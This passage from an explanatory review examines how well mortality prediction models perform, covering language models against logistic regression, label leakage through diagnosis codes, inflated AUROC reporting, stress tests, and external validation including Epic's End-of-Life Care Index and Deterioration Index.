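Qwen and MedGemma predicted survival for practically everyone, whatever input they were given, so they were useless despite being 89% to 90% accurate. The larger Gemma model scored 0.686 on the same records, so the records contained useful information that the other two models failed to use. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the smaller Gemma model's score on the records from 0.523 to 0.676 but did not help Qwen or MedGemma.

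Xue and colleagues also asked the models whether a clot was present, and with the scan alone the scores were between 0.496 and 0.528. Doctors use this scan to diagnose clots, and earlier specialist programs detect clots well from it, so the information was in the scan and the models failed to extract it. The first column is therefore not good evidence that chest scans contain no information about the risk of death.

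One likely reason is that these models accept only two-dimensional images, so the researchers arranged selected slices from each three-dimensional scan in a single image. The test therefore can't show whether a model able to process the whole scan could predict death. Any study with a near-chance result could include a similar check by testing the model on a question known to be answerable from the same inputs.

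Deaths after a lung clot seem fairly predictable. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested a different system on 555 INSPECT patients with a confirmed clot, 41 of whom died within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.813 (95% interval 0.746 to 0.873). The system had the radiologists' written conclusions, which Xue and colleagues withheld, as well as laboratory values and vital signs. The patients and the time horizon also differed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the radiologists' conclusions.

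### Language models against conventional models

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison here. It covers 15 language models and six conventional models on seven tasks, with patients from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. The tasks include death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, sepsis and kidney injury.

On the MIMIC-III patients, 27% of whom died in hospital, the language models predicted death with AUROCs between 0.701 and 0.870, compared with 0.908 for logistic regression and 0.909 for XGBoost. The best conventional model also had a higher AUROC than every language model on each of the other six tasks. For early admission to intensive care, however, one language model had a higher AUPRC than the best conventional model, at 0.854 against 0.847.

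The comparison favored the conventional models, which had been trained on 6,600 of these patients, while the language models made predictions without any such training. Still, a hospital with its own records would face the same choice between the two kinds of model. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

The near-chance results in this study were for readmission, where the language models scored between 0.43 and 0.52. Logistic regression scored 0.733 on the same patients, so the records did contain information that helps predict readmission. Most of the language models scored below 0.50, which means they tended to give readmitted patients a lower risk than the others. A plausible explanation is that they gave the sickest patients the highest risk, even though more than a quarter of the sample had died in hospital and could not be readmitted.

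#### Showing the model similar patients

Some researchers have tried to improve language models by putting similar past patients and their outcomes into the prompt. In an earlier study of glioma, a brain cancer, this raised a larger model's AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813. Zhan and colleagues point out that the method rewords the question, adds examples, and chooses examples similar to the patient, all at once. They tested each change separately on 5,666 records, 912 of them followed by death within 90 days.

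| Prompt | Mean AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's note, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% |
| Patient's note, wording matched to the prompts with examples | 0.858 | 75.1% |
| Note plus five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% |
| Note plus five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% |

Giving the model similar patients as examples was hardly better than giving it random ones (pooled difference 0.006, 95% interval −0.006 to 0.018). Similar patients lowered the AUROC by 0.034 compared with the note alone, and a better method of finding them recovered about half of that loss. A larger model scored 0.871 from the note alone, and adding examples lowered its score too.

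The search for similar patients had worked. Counting how many of the five retrieved patients had died gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for five random patients. The patient's own note was a much better guide, but adding the examples cut the weight the model gave it to about half. The model also became more likely to predict death as the number of deaths among the examples rose.

Accuracy, however, rose with the examples, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that they helped. With the note alone, the model predicted death for 36% of patients, when 16% died. With the examples, it predicted death for 18%, which raised accuracy by removing many false alarms. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 83.6% accurate, slightly better than the model was with either kind of example.

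#### An agent that selects its records

The system built by Bao and colleagues contrasts with these results. It is an agent that chooses step by step which records to retrieve and when to stop, assigning a probability to every option at each step. It uses the information available eight hours after arrival to predict death in emergency department patients.

The agent's 30-day AUROC was 0.871 over 8,565 entries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with 1,673 deaths. The entries cover eight conditions, including sepsis, pneumonia and brain haemorrhage. A mixed group makes ranking easier, because a model can raise its AUROC just by giving higher risk scores to patients with deadlier diseases. But the agent also ranked patients within single diseases, with AUROCs from 0.72 in a group of 38 people to 0.90 in 652 people with a brain haemorrhage.

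In intensive care, Bao and colleagues compared the agent with three established severity scores on the same patients. The agent used the first 12 hours of records, while the scores used 24. The agent reached 0.874 for brain haemorrhage, 0.15 to 0.24 above the scores, and 0.872 for brain injury, 0.11 to 0.17 above them. The other six conditions showed no clear difference. The advantage probably came from regular checks of consciousness and other neurological signs, which the agent retrieved hour by hour for nearly all the patients with brain conditions who had them.

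The study is good evidence that a system based on language-type models can predict death well when it has a broad record and gives graded probabilities. Its result can't be compared directly with the 0.870 of the best language model in *REACT-LLM*, because the patients, the moment of prediction and the horizon differ. The agent also starts from the patient's disease, which a doctor may not yet know eight hours after arrival.

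### Machine learning against logistic regression

Researchers argue most about logistic regression as a baseline. White and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression for clinical prediction. That review is now dated, since both the methods and the databases have grown, and more recent reviews find a small advantage for machine learning. For heart failure, *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* reports slightly higher average scores for machine learning when the models predict death over a short period, though the studies differed greatly in number and design.

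*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* collects 104 results from 30 reviews and primary studies across more than 18 disease categories. Logistic regression typically scored 0.78 to 0.80, random forests (which average many decision trees) 0.81 to 0.84, and boosted trees such as XGBoost 0.83 to 0.87. Neural networks scored only slightly higher, at 0.84 to 0.88. The diseases, sample sizes and inputs also differed between studies, so the averages don't show how much of the improvement came from the method.

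Comparisons on the same patients are more informative. Murray, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, used the records of 991 intensive-care patients in North Carolina, 97 of whom died. They expected machine learning to perform better because it could combine 27 measurements, including a score for how complicated each patient's medication was.

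| Model | AUROC for death in hospital |
|---|---|
| APACHE II score alone | 0.72 |
| SOFA score alone (measures organ failure) | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.83 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression with all 27 measurements | 0.86 |

None of the differences reached statistical significance, and the models did worse on later patients and on patients from Oregon. How good the support vector machine looks in this table depends on the baseline. It looks much better than APACHE II but no better than a regression with the same 27 measurements.

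When a machine-learning model only matches a regression, the flexible method found little in those inputs that a weighted sum had missed. One method may still be better than the other if the test set is too small to show the difference. The test set in North Carolina held fewer than 20 deaths, so an AUROC of 0.85 could plausibly be anything from about 0.74 to 0.96. Two models can also match without either being useful. In the dialysis study, logistic regression scored 0.710 and LightGBM scored 0.716, which are both mediocre. And because both models have the same inputs, a tie doesn't show what better measurements might add.

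A win over regression can also mislead if the regression was badly fitted. Logistic regression scored 0.624 for death in hospital in the study by Datta and colleagues and 0.908 in *REACT-LLM*, although both used MIMIC-III. Different patients and inputs explain some of the gap, and the apparent scoring of yes-or-no answers explains more. A new model that looked very impressive next to the first regression would look ordinary next to the second.

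Models with the same AUROC can still differ in ways that matter in use. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, neural networks trained on two large US health surveys ranked people about as well as other methods did, but their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of cases flagged and the share of non-cases left unflagged) dropped sharply at the chosen cut-off. Moving the cut-off might fix this, but a hospital that used the model as delivered would get very poor decisions.

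### Label leakage through diagnosis codes

All these comparisons assume that the inputs existed when the prediction was due. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested what happens when they did not. Hospitals record each patient's diagnoses for billing using standard ICD codes, which staff can revise during a stay and finalise only after discharge.

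Suppose a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies after a cardiac arrest some days later. On the first day the record lists only "abdominal pain", but the final list of codes includes the cardiac arrest. A model that predicts the death from the final list uses information that wasn't available on the first day.

Ramadan and colleagues used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. They trained three models on the codes alone, with no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs, and tested them on later admissions. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. These models outperformed published ones that used many more kinds of input from the same data.

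The most important codes show why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. Other codes were indirect signals, such as superficial injury to the cornea, which was the 17th most important code for XGBoost. The researchers suggest that recording such a minor injury may indicate a fairly stable patient, because staff had time to note it.

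Ramadan and colleagues looked at 100 heavily cited prediction studies that used the MIMIC databases. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within a single hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's diagnosis codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. The researchers suspect the problem may be worse in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check.

This objection applies to two of the comparisons above. *REACT-LLM* used 65 diagnosis codes and 27 procedure codes, along with measurements from the first 24 hours. It calls the codes admission diagnoses, but MIMIC assigns them after discharge, so its 0.908 for logistic regression may be too high. The language models had the same codes, so leakage alone is unlikely to explain why they did worse. However, a model trained on thousands of outcomes can learn how much each code reveals about the outcome. Datta and colleagues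 also included diagnoses and procedures from the stay in their structured data. Their 0.866 may therefore be inflated, which would make the notes look worse by comparison.

Some diagnosis codes, such as one for long-standing diabetes, describe conditions doctors already know about on admission, so they don't leak later information. A developer can check for leakage by removing every input recorded after the moment of prediction and running the comparison again. If the model's lead over the baseline disappears, the lead depended on those later inputs.

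A milder version of the problem occurs when an input was available in time but records a decision that doctors had already made because they expected the patient to die. Discharge summaries in the cancer study said whether the patient was going to a hospice. In nine of the 11 cancers, 85% to 91% of hospice patients died within 90 days. Zhan and colleagues set the moment of prediction after discharge, so using this information was legitimate. But identifying these patients as high-risk improves a model's score without giving doctors new information. When the researchers removed the 176 hospice patients, about 3% of the test records, the mean AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.840.

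### Which patients are in the test

The hospice result also shows how the choice of patients (the cohort) changes the score. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.874 at 90 days and 0.871 at one year for predicting whether heart patients in the MIMIC data die after leaving hospital. It also describes a larger group of easy cases, the patients who died before discharge, whom some datasets include. A model can easily identify these patients because they never leave hospital alive, so including them raises the score without improving any prediction a doctor could use. It isn't clear whether the earlier studies in that paper's comparison had left them out.

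Developers also choose the moment of prediction. They can start from each admission and follow the patient forward, as a hospital would, or start from each death and work back to a suitable date, such as a year before. Nobody treating a patient knows which date that is, and working backwards usually means dropping patients whose outcome is unclear and all but one admission per patient. The remaining group is tidier than the patients the model will be used on, so a result from it, whether near chance or strong, may not hold for them.

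Researchers can also change the ratio of deaths to survivors in the test data. The dialysis study tested its models on the full data, in which few patients died, and on samples with one survivor for every death. For logistic regression on clinical measurements, the AUROC was 0.710 in the full data and 0.714 in the balanced samples, while the AUPRC rose from 0.222 to 0.726. The model was the same, but balancing the samples raised the base rate, and therefore the chance level of the AUPRC, to 50%.

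Cohorts from the same database can have very different death rates. The in-hospital death rate was about 13% in the MIMIC-III data used by Datta and colleagues and 27% in the MIMIC-III sample in *REACT-LLM*. Because both come from MIMIC-III, a reader could easily but wrongly assume that the patients were comparable.

### The surplus above round numbers

Some published comparisons are also the best of several attempts, and White and colleagues explain the surplus of AUROCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 this way. The surplus remained when they counted only the best value from each abstract, so weaker models reported alongside the best one don't seem to explain it. Many more values than expected also fell just above 0.8 in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative findings, so the surplus doesn't seem to arise simply because journals reject weak results. White and colleagues take this as some evidence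 that authors, more than editors, produce the surplus.

They list ways in which a researcher can push a score over a threshold, sometimes without meaning to. These include:

- fitting hundreds of models on different sets of inputs and reporting the best
- removing patients whose outcomes are hard to fit
- trying several random splits of the data and keeping the most flattering one
- testing a model on the same patients that it learned from.

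Several of these problems would also distort a comparison with a baseline. If a team tries 200 versions of its own model and one version of logistic regression, its model has far more chances to score well by luck. The number of attempts seldom appears in an abstract.

The surplus is thousands of values out of about 214,000, excluding confidence limits. That is strong evidence of a habit in the field, but it doesn't show whether a particular 0.71 is inflated. A model with a published score of 0.71 might really perform at that level, or its true score might be 0.66 and the published figure a lucky result from a seventh attempt. Only a new test, preferably with a plan published beforehand, can distinguish the two.

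### Tests with altered records

A mortality model can have dangerous gaps that its AUROC doesn't show, even when that AUROC is free of leakage and selective reporting. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested whether mortality models' predictions change when a patient gets much worse. They trained several kinds of model on the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, using 21,139 stays from the MIMIC-III database and 30,681 from the eICU database.

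The researchers then built 177,507 artificial test cases by taking the real records of a few patients who had survived with healthy readings and changing one or more measurements to critical levels. In one set they changed only the breathing rate. In others they changed blood pressure, blood sugar, heart rate and temperature together, or lowered the scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, speech and movement responses. In 12 more cases they worsened a healthy record step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error.

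The models missed 66% of the injuries. When only one vital sign was critical, logistic regression detected 37.7% of the cases and an LSTM, a neural network designed for data that change over time, detected 37.8%. A larger LSTM that processes each measurement separately before combining them detected 22.4%.

The larger network gave a risk near zero in 15 cases of severe brain injury. For body temperatures below 34 °C, it predicted a risk between 1% and 8%, below the 22% alarm threshold. The smaller network rated a patient with a severe coma score as much safer than one with a moderate score. Logistic regression did better on the coma scale, giving every severe case a risk of at least 30%. For each vital sign, though, its predicted risk was high at only one end of the range, because a weighted sum has trouble giving a high risk to both very low and very high values.

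#### How a good average hides a blind spot

A model can fail these tests and still have a good AUROC. The AUROC is the share of survivors who scored lower than a patient who died, averaged over all the deaths, so a rare kind of death has very little influence on it.

The MIMIC-III test set in this study held about 3,170 stays, of which about 420 ended in death. Suppose that eight of the patients who died had a dangerously low temperature and few other warning signs, and that a model scored them lower than every survivor. If it did well on the remaining 412 deaths, with an average of 0.85, its overall AUROC would be

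(412 × 0.85 + 8 × 0) / 420 = 0.834.

The worst possible performance on those eight patients lowers the score by less than 0.02. If the test set contained no such patients, poor performance on them would not lower it.

A model can also rank patients in ordinary records well without using every measurement, because critical values tend to occur together. A patient in shock has low blood pressure, a fast pulse and rapid breathing, so a model that uses only breathing will rank most of these patients correctly. Its failure to respond to blood pressure shows only when someone changes the blood pressure and leaves the breathing normal, as in the artificial cases.

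The main objection to these test cases is that they describe patients who are rare and may not exist, such as one whose temperature stays critical for 48 hours while everything else remains healthy. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases. For the other 177,489, the researchers inferred the label from published ranges and counted a persistently critical reading as a death. Many real patients with one dangerous reading survive because staff treat them. A model trained on their records could correctly learn that such patients usually live, and still be useless as an alarm. The 66% therefore measures how often the models disagree with a medical rule, which isn't the same as the share of real deaths they would miss.

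The objection doesn't apply when predicted risk falls as a patient's consciousness gets worse, since no plausible group of patients would produce that pattern. Developers can run these tests before a model goes into use, starting from only a handful of records. The results also matter for choosing a baseline, because logistic regression responded to the coma scale more consistently than either neural network, and comparing AUROCs would not show this advantage.

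## What happens to mortality models in other hospitals and whole populations

Most hospitals that use a mortality model buy it from a vendor or take it from a paper, so the AUROC they see beforehand comes from patients elsewhere. External validation shows how much of that performance carries over.

Yao, Li and colleagues trained models on the Boston records in MIMIC-IV to predict which intensive-care patients with sepsis and liver injury would die in hospital (*Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, 2026). They then ran the models unchanged on 229 patients in Xiaogan, China. For death within 28 days, the AUROC was 0.850 on Boston patients held back from training and 0.763 in Xiaogan. For death within seven days, it fell from 0.840 to 0.720.

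### Why performance falls

The study's patients differed between hospitals. All had to have a bilirubin level above 34.2 µmol/L to enter, but the median was 97.5 in Boston and 37.2 in Xiaogan, where three quarters of patients were below 52. Because nearly all the Xiaogan patients had similar, slightly raised levels, bilirubin could hardly distinguish those who would die from those who would survive. Lactate, another warning sign, also varied much less in Xiaogan. Such similarity among patients limits the AUROC a model can reach.

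On the first day in intensive care, 71% of the Boston patients were on a ventilator, compared with 23% in Xiaogan. Yet 45.9% of the Xiaogan patients died in hospital within 28 days. Even if every ventilated patient there died, at least 53 of the 105 deaths were among patients who were not on a ventilator that day. The models used ventilation as an input, but whether a patient is ventilated depends on doctors' decisions as well as on how ill the patient is. A model trained where most sick patients get a ventilator may learn that a patient without one is fairly safe, which was untrue in Xiaogan.

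Hospitals differ in how completely they record patient data. Yao and colleagues excluded patients who were missing more than 30% of the measurements or had no recorded outcome. This removed 20% of eligible patients in Boston and 37% in Xiaogan, so the Xiaogan result covers only patients with fairly complete records.

A model can also depend on how doctors at one hospital word their notes. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, 2025) describes a Stanford model for patients whose cancer has spread. The phrase "total by" in a doctor's note was one of the strongest predictors of shorter survival. Stanford doctors often used it when adding up tumour sizes for patients in clinical trials, who had often run out of standard treatments. At a hospital with a different note template, the phrase could have no link to survival.

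Yao and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 12 counted as a survivor. When they checked their records against a follow-up file that could include deaths after discharge, the two disagreed for 16 of the 229 Xiaogan patients. A hospital that sends more dying patients home will record fewer deaths, so a model will seem to raise more false alarms there even if its predictions are right.

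Overfitting to quirks of the training records adds to all of these and lowers the score on new patients even if the new hospital is very similar.

### What published validations found

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count of how often intensive-care models are tested at other hospitals. It covers 572 studies of machine-learning models that predicted death or another sudden deterioration, such as sepsis or kidney injury. Only 84 tested the model at a hospital that did not supply its training data, including 41 of the 329 studies that predicted death.

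After allowing for sampling error, the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 for nearly half of the models and by 0.391 for one, but rose by 0.140 for another. The average drop was about the same for models that predicted death as for the others.

Seventy of the 84 studies used MIMIC or eICU, a database from many US hospitals, and 36 used no other data. The average loss in performance therefore mostly reflects moving models between American hospitals with good electronic records. The loss could well be larger at a hospital in another country, as it was at Xiaogan.

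Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted death in hospital for patients with strokes, head injuries and other severe brain conditions, using information recorded in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They trained and internally tested the model on records from 6,842 patients in MIMIC-IV, then tested it externally on 5,236 patients in eICU, of whom 686 died. The AUROC fell from 0.841 in the internal test to 0.801 in the external one, a typical loss.

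Cheng and colleagues trained six kinds of model, and the performance of each fell by between 0.036 and 0.040 when it was moved from one database to the other. Logistic regression declined as much as the neural network and the boosted trees. If overfitting were the main cause, the more flexible methods should have declined more, so differences between the two databases are the more likely explanation.

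The model's AUROC of 0.801 is good on most scales, but 69.7% of the eICU patients it flagged as high risk left hospital alive. This happened mainly because the model flagged about a quarter of the survivors, and survivors outnumbered deaths by nearly seven to one. Using the model in different hospitals was not the main reason, since 63.0% of the patients it flagged in Boston also survived. Cheng and colleagues therefore say that nobody should use the flag on its own to limit treatment.

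*Colorectal Cancer ICU Risk Model Fails External Validation* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much worse result from a 2026 study in *BMC Cancer*. The researchers used MIMIC-IV to predict death within 28 days among elderly intensive-care patients with colorectal cancer. They compared 20 algorithms and chose the best, which had 14 inputs and an internal AUROC of 0.825. On eICU patients, its AUROC was 0.615 and it overestimated the risk of death.

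That score is weak but not near chance by the definitions used here. The eICU group was small and few of its patients died, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. Choosing the best of 20 algorithms also tends to inflate the internal score. The researchers had already put the model online as an interactive tool.

Some models perform almost as well in a new population. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues converted Danish and Norwegian registries to a common data format and used them to predict death within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. A model trained on Danish patients scored 0.806 in Denmark and 0.791 in Norway, and one trained on Norwegian patients scored 0.802 in Norway and 0.784 in Denmark.

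These figures also allow a fairer test of how much performance a hospital would lose by importing a model, because they compare imported and local models on the same patients. On Norwegian patients, the Danish model scored 0.791 and Norway's own model scored 0.802, so importing would lower the score by 0.011. In Denmark, importing the Norwegian model would lower it by 0.022. Comparing one model's scores at home and abroad mixes this loss with any difference in how predictable the two groups of patients are.

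In *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio*, sepsis models trained on eICU did as well on MIMIC-IV patients as on eICU patients. This may be because eICU covers many hospitals, so the models learned fewer patterns specific to one hospital than they would have from MIMIC-IV, whose records all come from Boston. The scores were also modest to begin with, so they had less room to fall.

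| Model and source | Trained on | Tested on | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain conditions, Cheng and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.841 | 0.801 |
| Sepsis with liver injury, 28 days, Yao and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Xiaogan | 0.850 | 0.763 |
| Same patients, 7 days, Yao and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Xiaogan | 0.840 | 0.720 |
| Colorectal cancer in intensive care, Yesil | MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.825 | 0.615 |
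| Colorectal surgery, Wiqvist and colleagues | Denmark | Norway | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Colorectal surgery, Wiqvist and colleagues | Norway | Denmark | 0.802 | 0.784 |
| Sepsis, *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis* | eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.70–0.74 | 0.739 |

### What range a new hospital should expect

Even if a model's average performance doesn't drop in new settings, it will do better in some hospitals than in others. Florian van Leeuwen and colleagues measured this variation in 469 clinical prediction models that had at least one external validation. According to a summary by Statistics Views, a model's AUROC typically varies between settings by around 0.05. The researchers treat this as a standard deviation, so a model that averages 0.70 will usually score between 0.60 and 0.80.

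More validations elsewhere would give a better estimate of the model's average performance, but they would not narrow that range, because the next hospital would still differ from the average by an unknown amount. Most of the models had only one or two external validations, so even the average was uncertain.

A hospital can combine the two findings into a rough forecast by subtracting the average loss of 0.037 from the published internal AUROC and allowing 0.10 either way. A model published at 0.80 should then score about 0.76, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.86. One published at 0.70 could score as low as 0.56, which is near chance. Every model in the table falls inside its forecast range except the colorectal cancer model from MIMIC-IV, whose range would have been 0.69 to 0.89.

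The forecast is probably too narrow for intensive-care models, since Rockenschaub and colleagues found changes that varied much more than chance would explain. It is narrower than the prediction interval for heart-valve models, partly because that interval covers many different models, while the forecast covers a single model used in different places.

A hospital can find out where in the range a model falls only by testing it on its own patients, and a small test won't settle the question. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Apelian, 2026) reports a risk calculator for death within 30 days of surgery for gynaecological cancer. On 416 new patients its AUROC was 0.752, with a 95% interval from 0.570 to 0.935, which runs from near chance to outstanding. The calculator caught 57.1% of the deaths at one cut-off, and a shorter version caught 42.9%. These are four sevenths and three sevenths, so perhaps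 only seven patients died.

The result for complications was much clearer in the same 416 patients because complications are far more common than deaths. The AUROC was 0.698, with an interval from 0.641 to 0.755. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a hospital needs about 125 deaths to measure an AUROC of 0.75 to within 0.05 either way. If 3% of patients die, that takes roughly 4,200 admissions.

### Epic's built-in tools

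Many hospitals get their predictions from the company that supplies their electronic records. Epic Systems, which had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, includes several predictive models in its software. In 2026, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled the independent tests of these models, covering 22 studies, 2.3 million patients and 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

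| Epic model | What it predicts | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Unplanned move to intensive care, or death on the ward | 0.79 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death within a year | 0.76 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model | Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Risk of Patient No-Show | Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The two models that predict death, alone or together with other events, both scored above the weak range. But the End-of-Life Care Index, the Readmission Model and the Sepsis Model all scored below the confidence intervals Epic had reported for them. The Deterioration Index nearly matched Epic's figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled estimate for that index of 0.79 (0.77 to 0.80) over 542,983 hospital stays, compared with 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) from Epic's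 three sites.

A single hospital's result can still be far from the average of 0.79. Heterogeneity (I²) across studies of the index was 97.2%, which means that nearly all the variation between them was real rather than sampling error. One of the pooled studies had an AUROC of 0.72. An earlier paper, *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*, reported 0.631 (0.571 to 0.686) for the index in patients for whom a rival index, MCURES, scored 0.800. MCURES could rank those patients, so the low figure came from the index or its inputs.

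The chance that a flagged patient would deteriorate varied even more between studies than how well the index ranked patients. In one large study, a cut-off of 41 identified half of the patients who deteriorated, but only 6% of flagged patients did so. Raising the cut-off to 54 increased that share to 14% but identified only 24% of the patients who deteriorated. In a study of COVID-19 patients, where the index had almost the same AUROC, 74% of patients above a cut-off of 69 deteriorated. That study used a higher cut-off, and its patients were much sicker as a group. The results at the cut-off of 41 imply that only about 1% of patients in the large study deteriorated.

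An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered the company's first-generation models. The spokesperson said hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and an independent validation in four health systems appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models. The reply is reasonable for sepsis because Epic can point to a new test, but the company cited no new test of the End-of-Life Care Index. The new sepsis results also don't apply to hospitals that still run an older version.

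### The End-of-Life Care Index in cancer patients

The End-of-Life Care Index is a logistic regression that scores every adult from 0 to 100 using age and other demographic data, laboratory results, illnesses and drugs. Hospitals use it to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about what care they would want near the end of life. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.90 at three sites, and 0.86 for cancer patients.

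Gensheimer tested the index on 1,399 outpatients at Stanford's clinics whose cancer had spread. Of the 1,283 whose status after a year was known, 297 had died. The index's AUROC was 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76). Stanford's own cancer model scored 0.82 on the same patients, so deaths in this group could be predicted better than the index predicted them.

The gap was widest in the oldest third of patients, those aged 73 or over, where the index scored 0.70 and the Stanford model 0.82. Among those aged 60 or under, the scores were 0.81 and 0.85. The index has no information on cancer stage, because hospitals don't reliably store it in a form that software can read. It also depends on diagnosis codes that staff enter by hand, and these codes vary between hospitals. Stanford's model had 4,279 inputs, including text from notes, and was trained on Stanford's own patients. Gensheimer warns that the model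 would not work well at another hospital.

Epic set its "high-risk" cut-off at a score of 45. In its general population, 25% of patients flagged at that cut-off died within a year. At Stanford, 484 patients scored 45 or more and 186 of them died, a positive predictive value of 38%. The base rate of death was also higher at Stanford, at 23% compared with about 1.5% in Epic's population. Flagged patients were therefore about 17 times as likely to die as the average patient in Epic's population, but less than twice as likely at Stanford.

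The paper gives the Stanford model's positive predictive value as 0.65 when it flags the same number of patients, 484. That can't be right, because it would mean 315 of them died, and only 297 patients died in total. The model flagged 75% of the patients who died, or about 223, which implies a positive predictive value of about 0.46.

Epic states that the score is not a calibrated probability, and the Stanford results show why a hospital has to recalibrate it before reading it as one. Among patients who scored below the high-risk cut-off, 14% died within a year, which would be a very high risk in Epic's general population. A cancer clinic would need to use its own records to work out what each score means, and then choose a new cut-off.

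The table gives the net benefit among the 1,283 patients for two risk thresholds at which a doctor would raise the subject.

| Risk at which a conversation is worthwhile | Talk to everyone | Index, score 45 or more | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −32 | +87 | +136 |
| 10% | +187 | +153 | +194 |

At a 25% threshold the index is clearly useful, though less so than the local model. At 10%, the clinic would do better to talk to everyone than to follow the index, because 14% of the patients it leaves out will die within the year. Most doctors would probably set a low threshold for a conversation with patients whose cancer has spread, since an early conversation usually does little harm. Deaths missing from the records complicate these figures. Gensheimer added Social Security data to the hospital's records, but that source is incomplete too, and uncounted deaths make a model appear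 to overestimate risk.

### Whole populations

Models for a whole population of adults often have higher AUROCs than models for hospital patients, because the risk of death varies more across a whole population. This is partly why the End-of-Life Care Index had a higher AUROC among all adults than among cancer patients.

In *Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models*, Bergquist, Schaffter and colleagues (2024) describe a competition they ran to predict patient deaths. The 345 participants, in 25 teams from 10 countries, trained their models on the records of more than 1.1 million patients. The organisers then tested the models on patients seen over the following year in a large health system. The winning model had an AUROC of 0.947 (0.942 to 0.951).

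The model's AUPRC was 0.487, so on average across cut-offs about half of the patients it flagged survived the period. The accuracy of models trained on the same data also differed by race and sex, so the 0.947 does not apply equally to everyone.

The two figures are compatible because the AUROC compares people with each other, while the positive predictive value depends on how many survivors there are. Suppose that 1,500 of 100,000 adults die within a year, the 1.5% base rate in Epic's population. If the scores follow the same pair of bell curves as in the earlier examples and the model is calibrated, the numbers are approximately these:

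| | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a risk of death above 50% | 5 | 185 | 514 |
| Deaths among them | 3 | 120 | 369 |
| Deaths among the 1,000 people at highest risk | 172 | 373 | 558 |

A perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.90 gives only 185 people in 100,000 a greater than 50% risk of dying within the year, and they account for 8% of the deaths. The other 92% of deaths are among people the model predicts will survive. Because the average risk is only 1.5%, someone with 20 times that risk still has a 70% chance of surviving.

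The same model is still informative. More than a third of the 1,000 people it ranks highest die, compared with 15 in a random 1,000. Using the list, a health system with staff for 1,000 home visits would reach far more of the people who die than it would without it. But it could not use the list to pick out people who were certain, or even likely, to die.

*Predictive modeling of U.S. health care spending in late life*, by Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (*Science*, 2018), examined this limit in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. A quarter of Medicare spending goes to people in their last year of life. This spending, which commentators often call waste, would be avoidable waste only if doctors could tell in advance who was going to die.

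Einav and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on insurance claims to predict each person's risk of dying within a year, and added up spending by predicted risk. Less than 5% of spending went to people with a predicted risk above 50%. They also found that 30% to 50% of the concentration of spending on people who died arose because sick people cost more, whether or not they recover.

Claims contain diagnoses and procedures but few test results and no doctors' notes, so a newer model with richer records could find more people at high risk. The right-hand column of the table suggests that even with an AUROC of 0.947, three quarters of the deaths would still be among people with a better than even chance of surviving the year.

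## Weak predictors that were put into use

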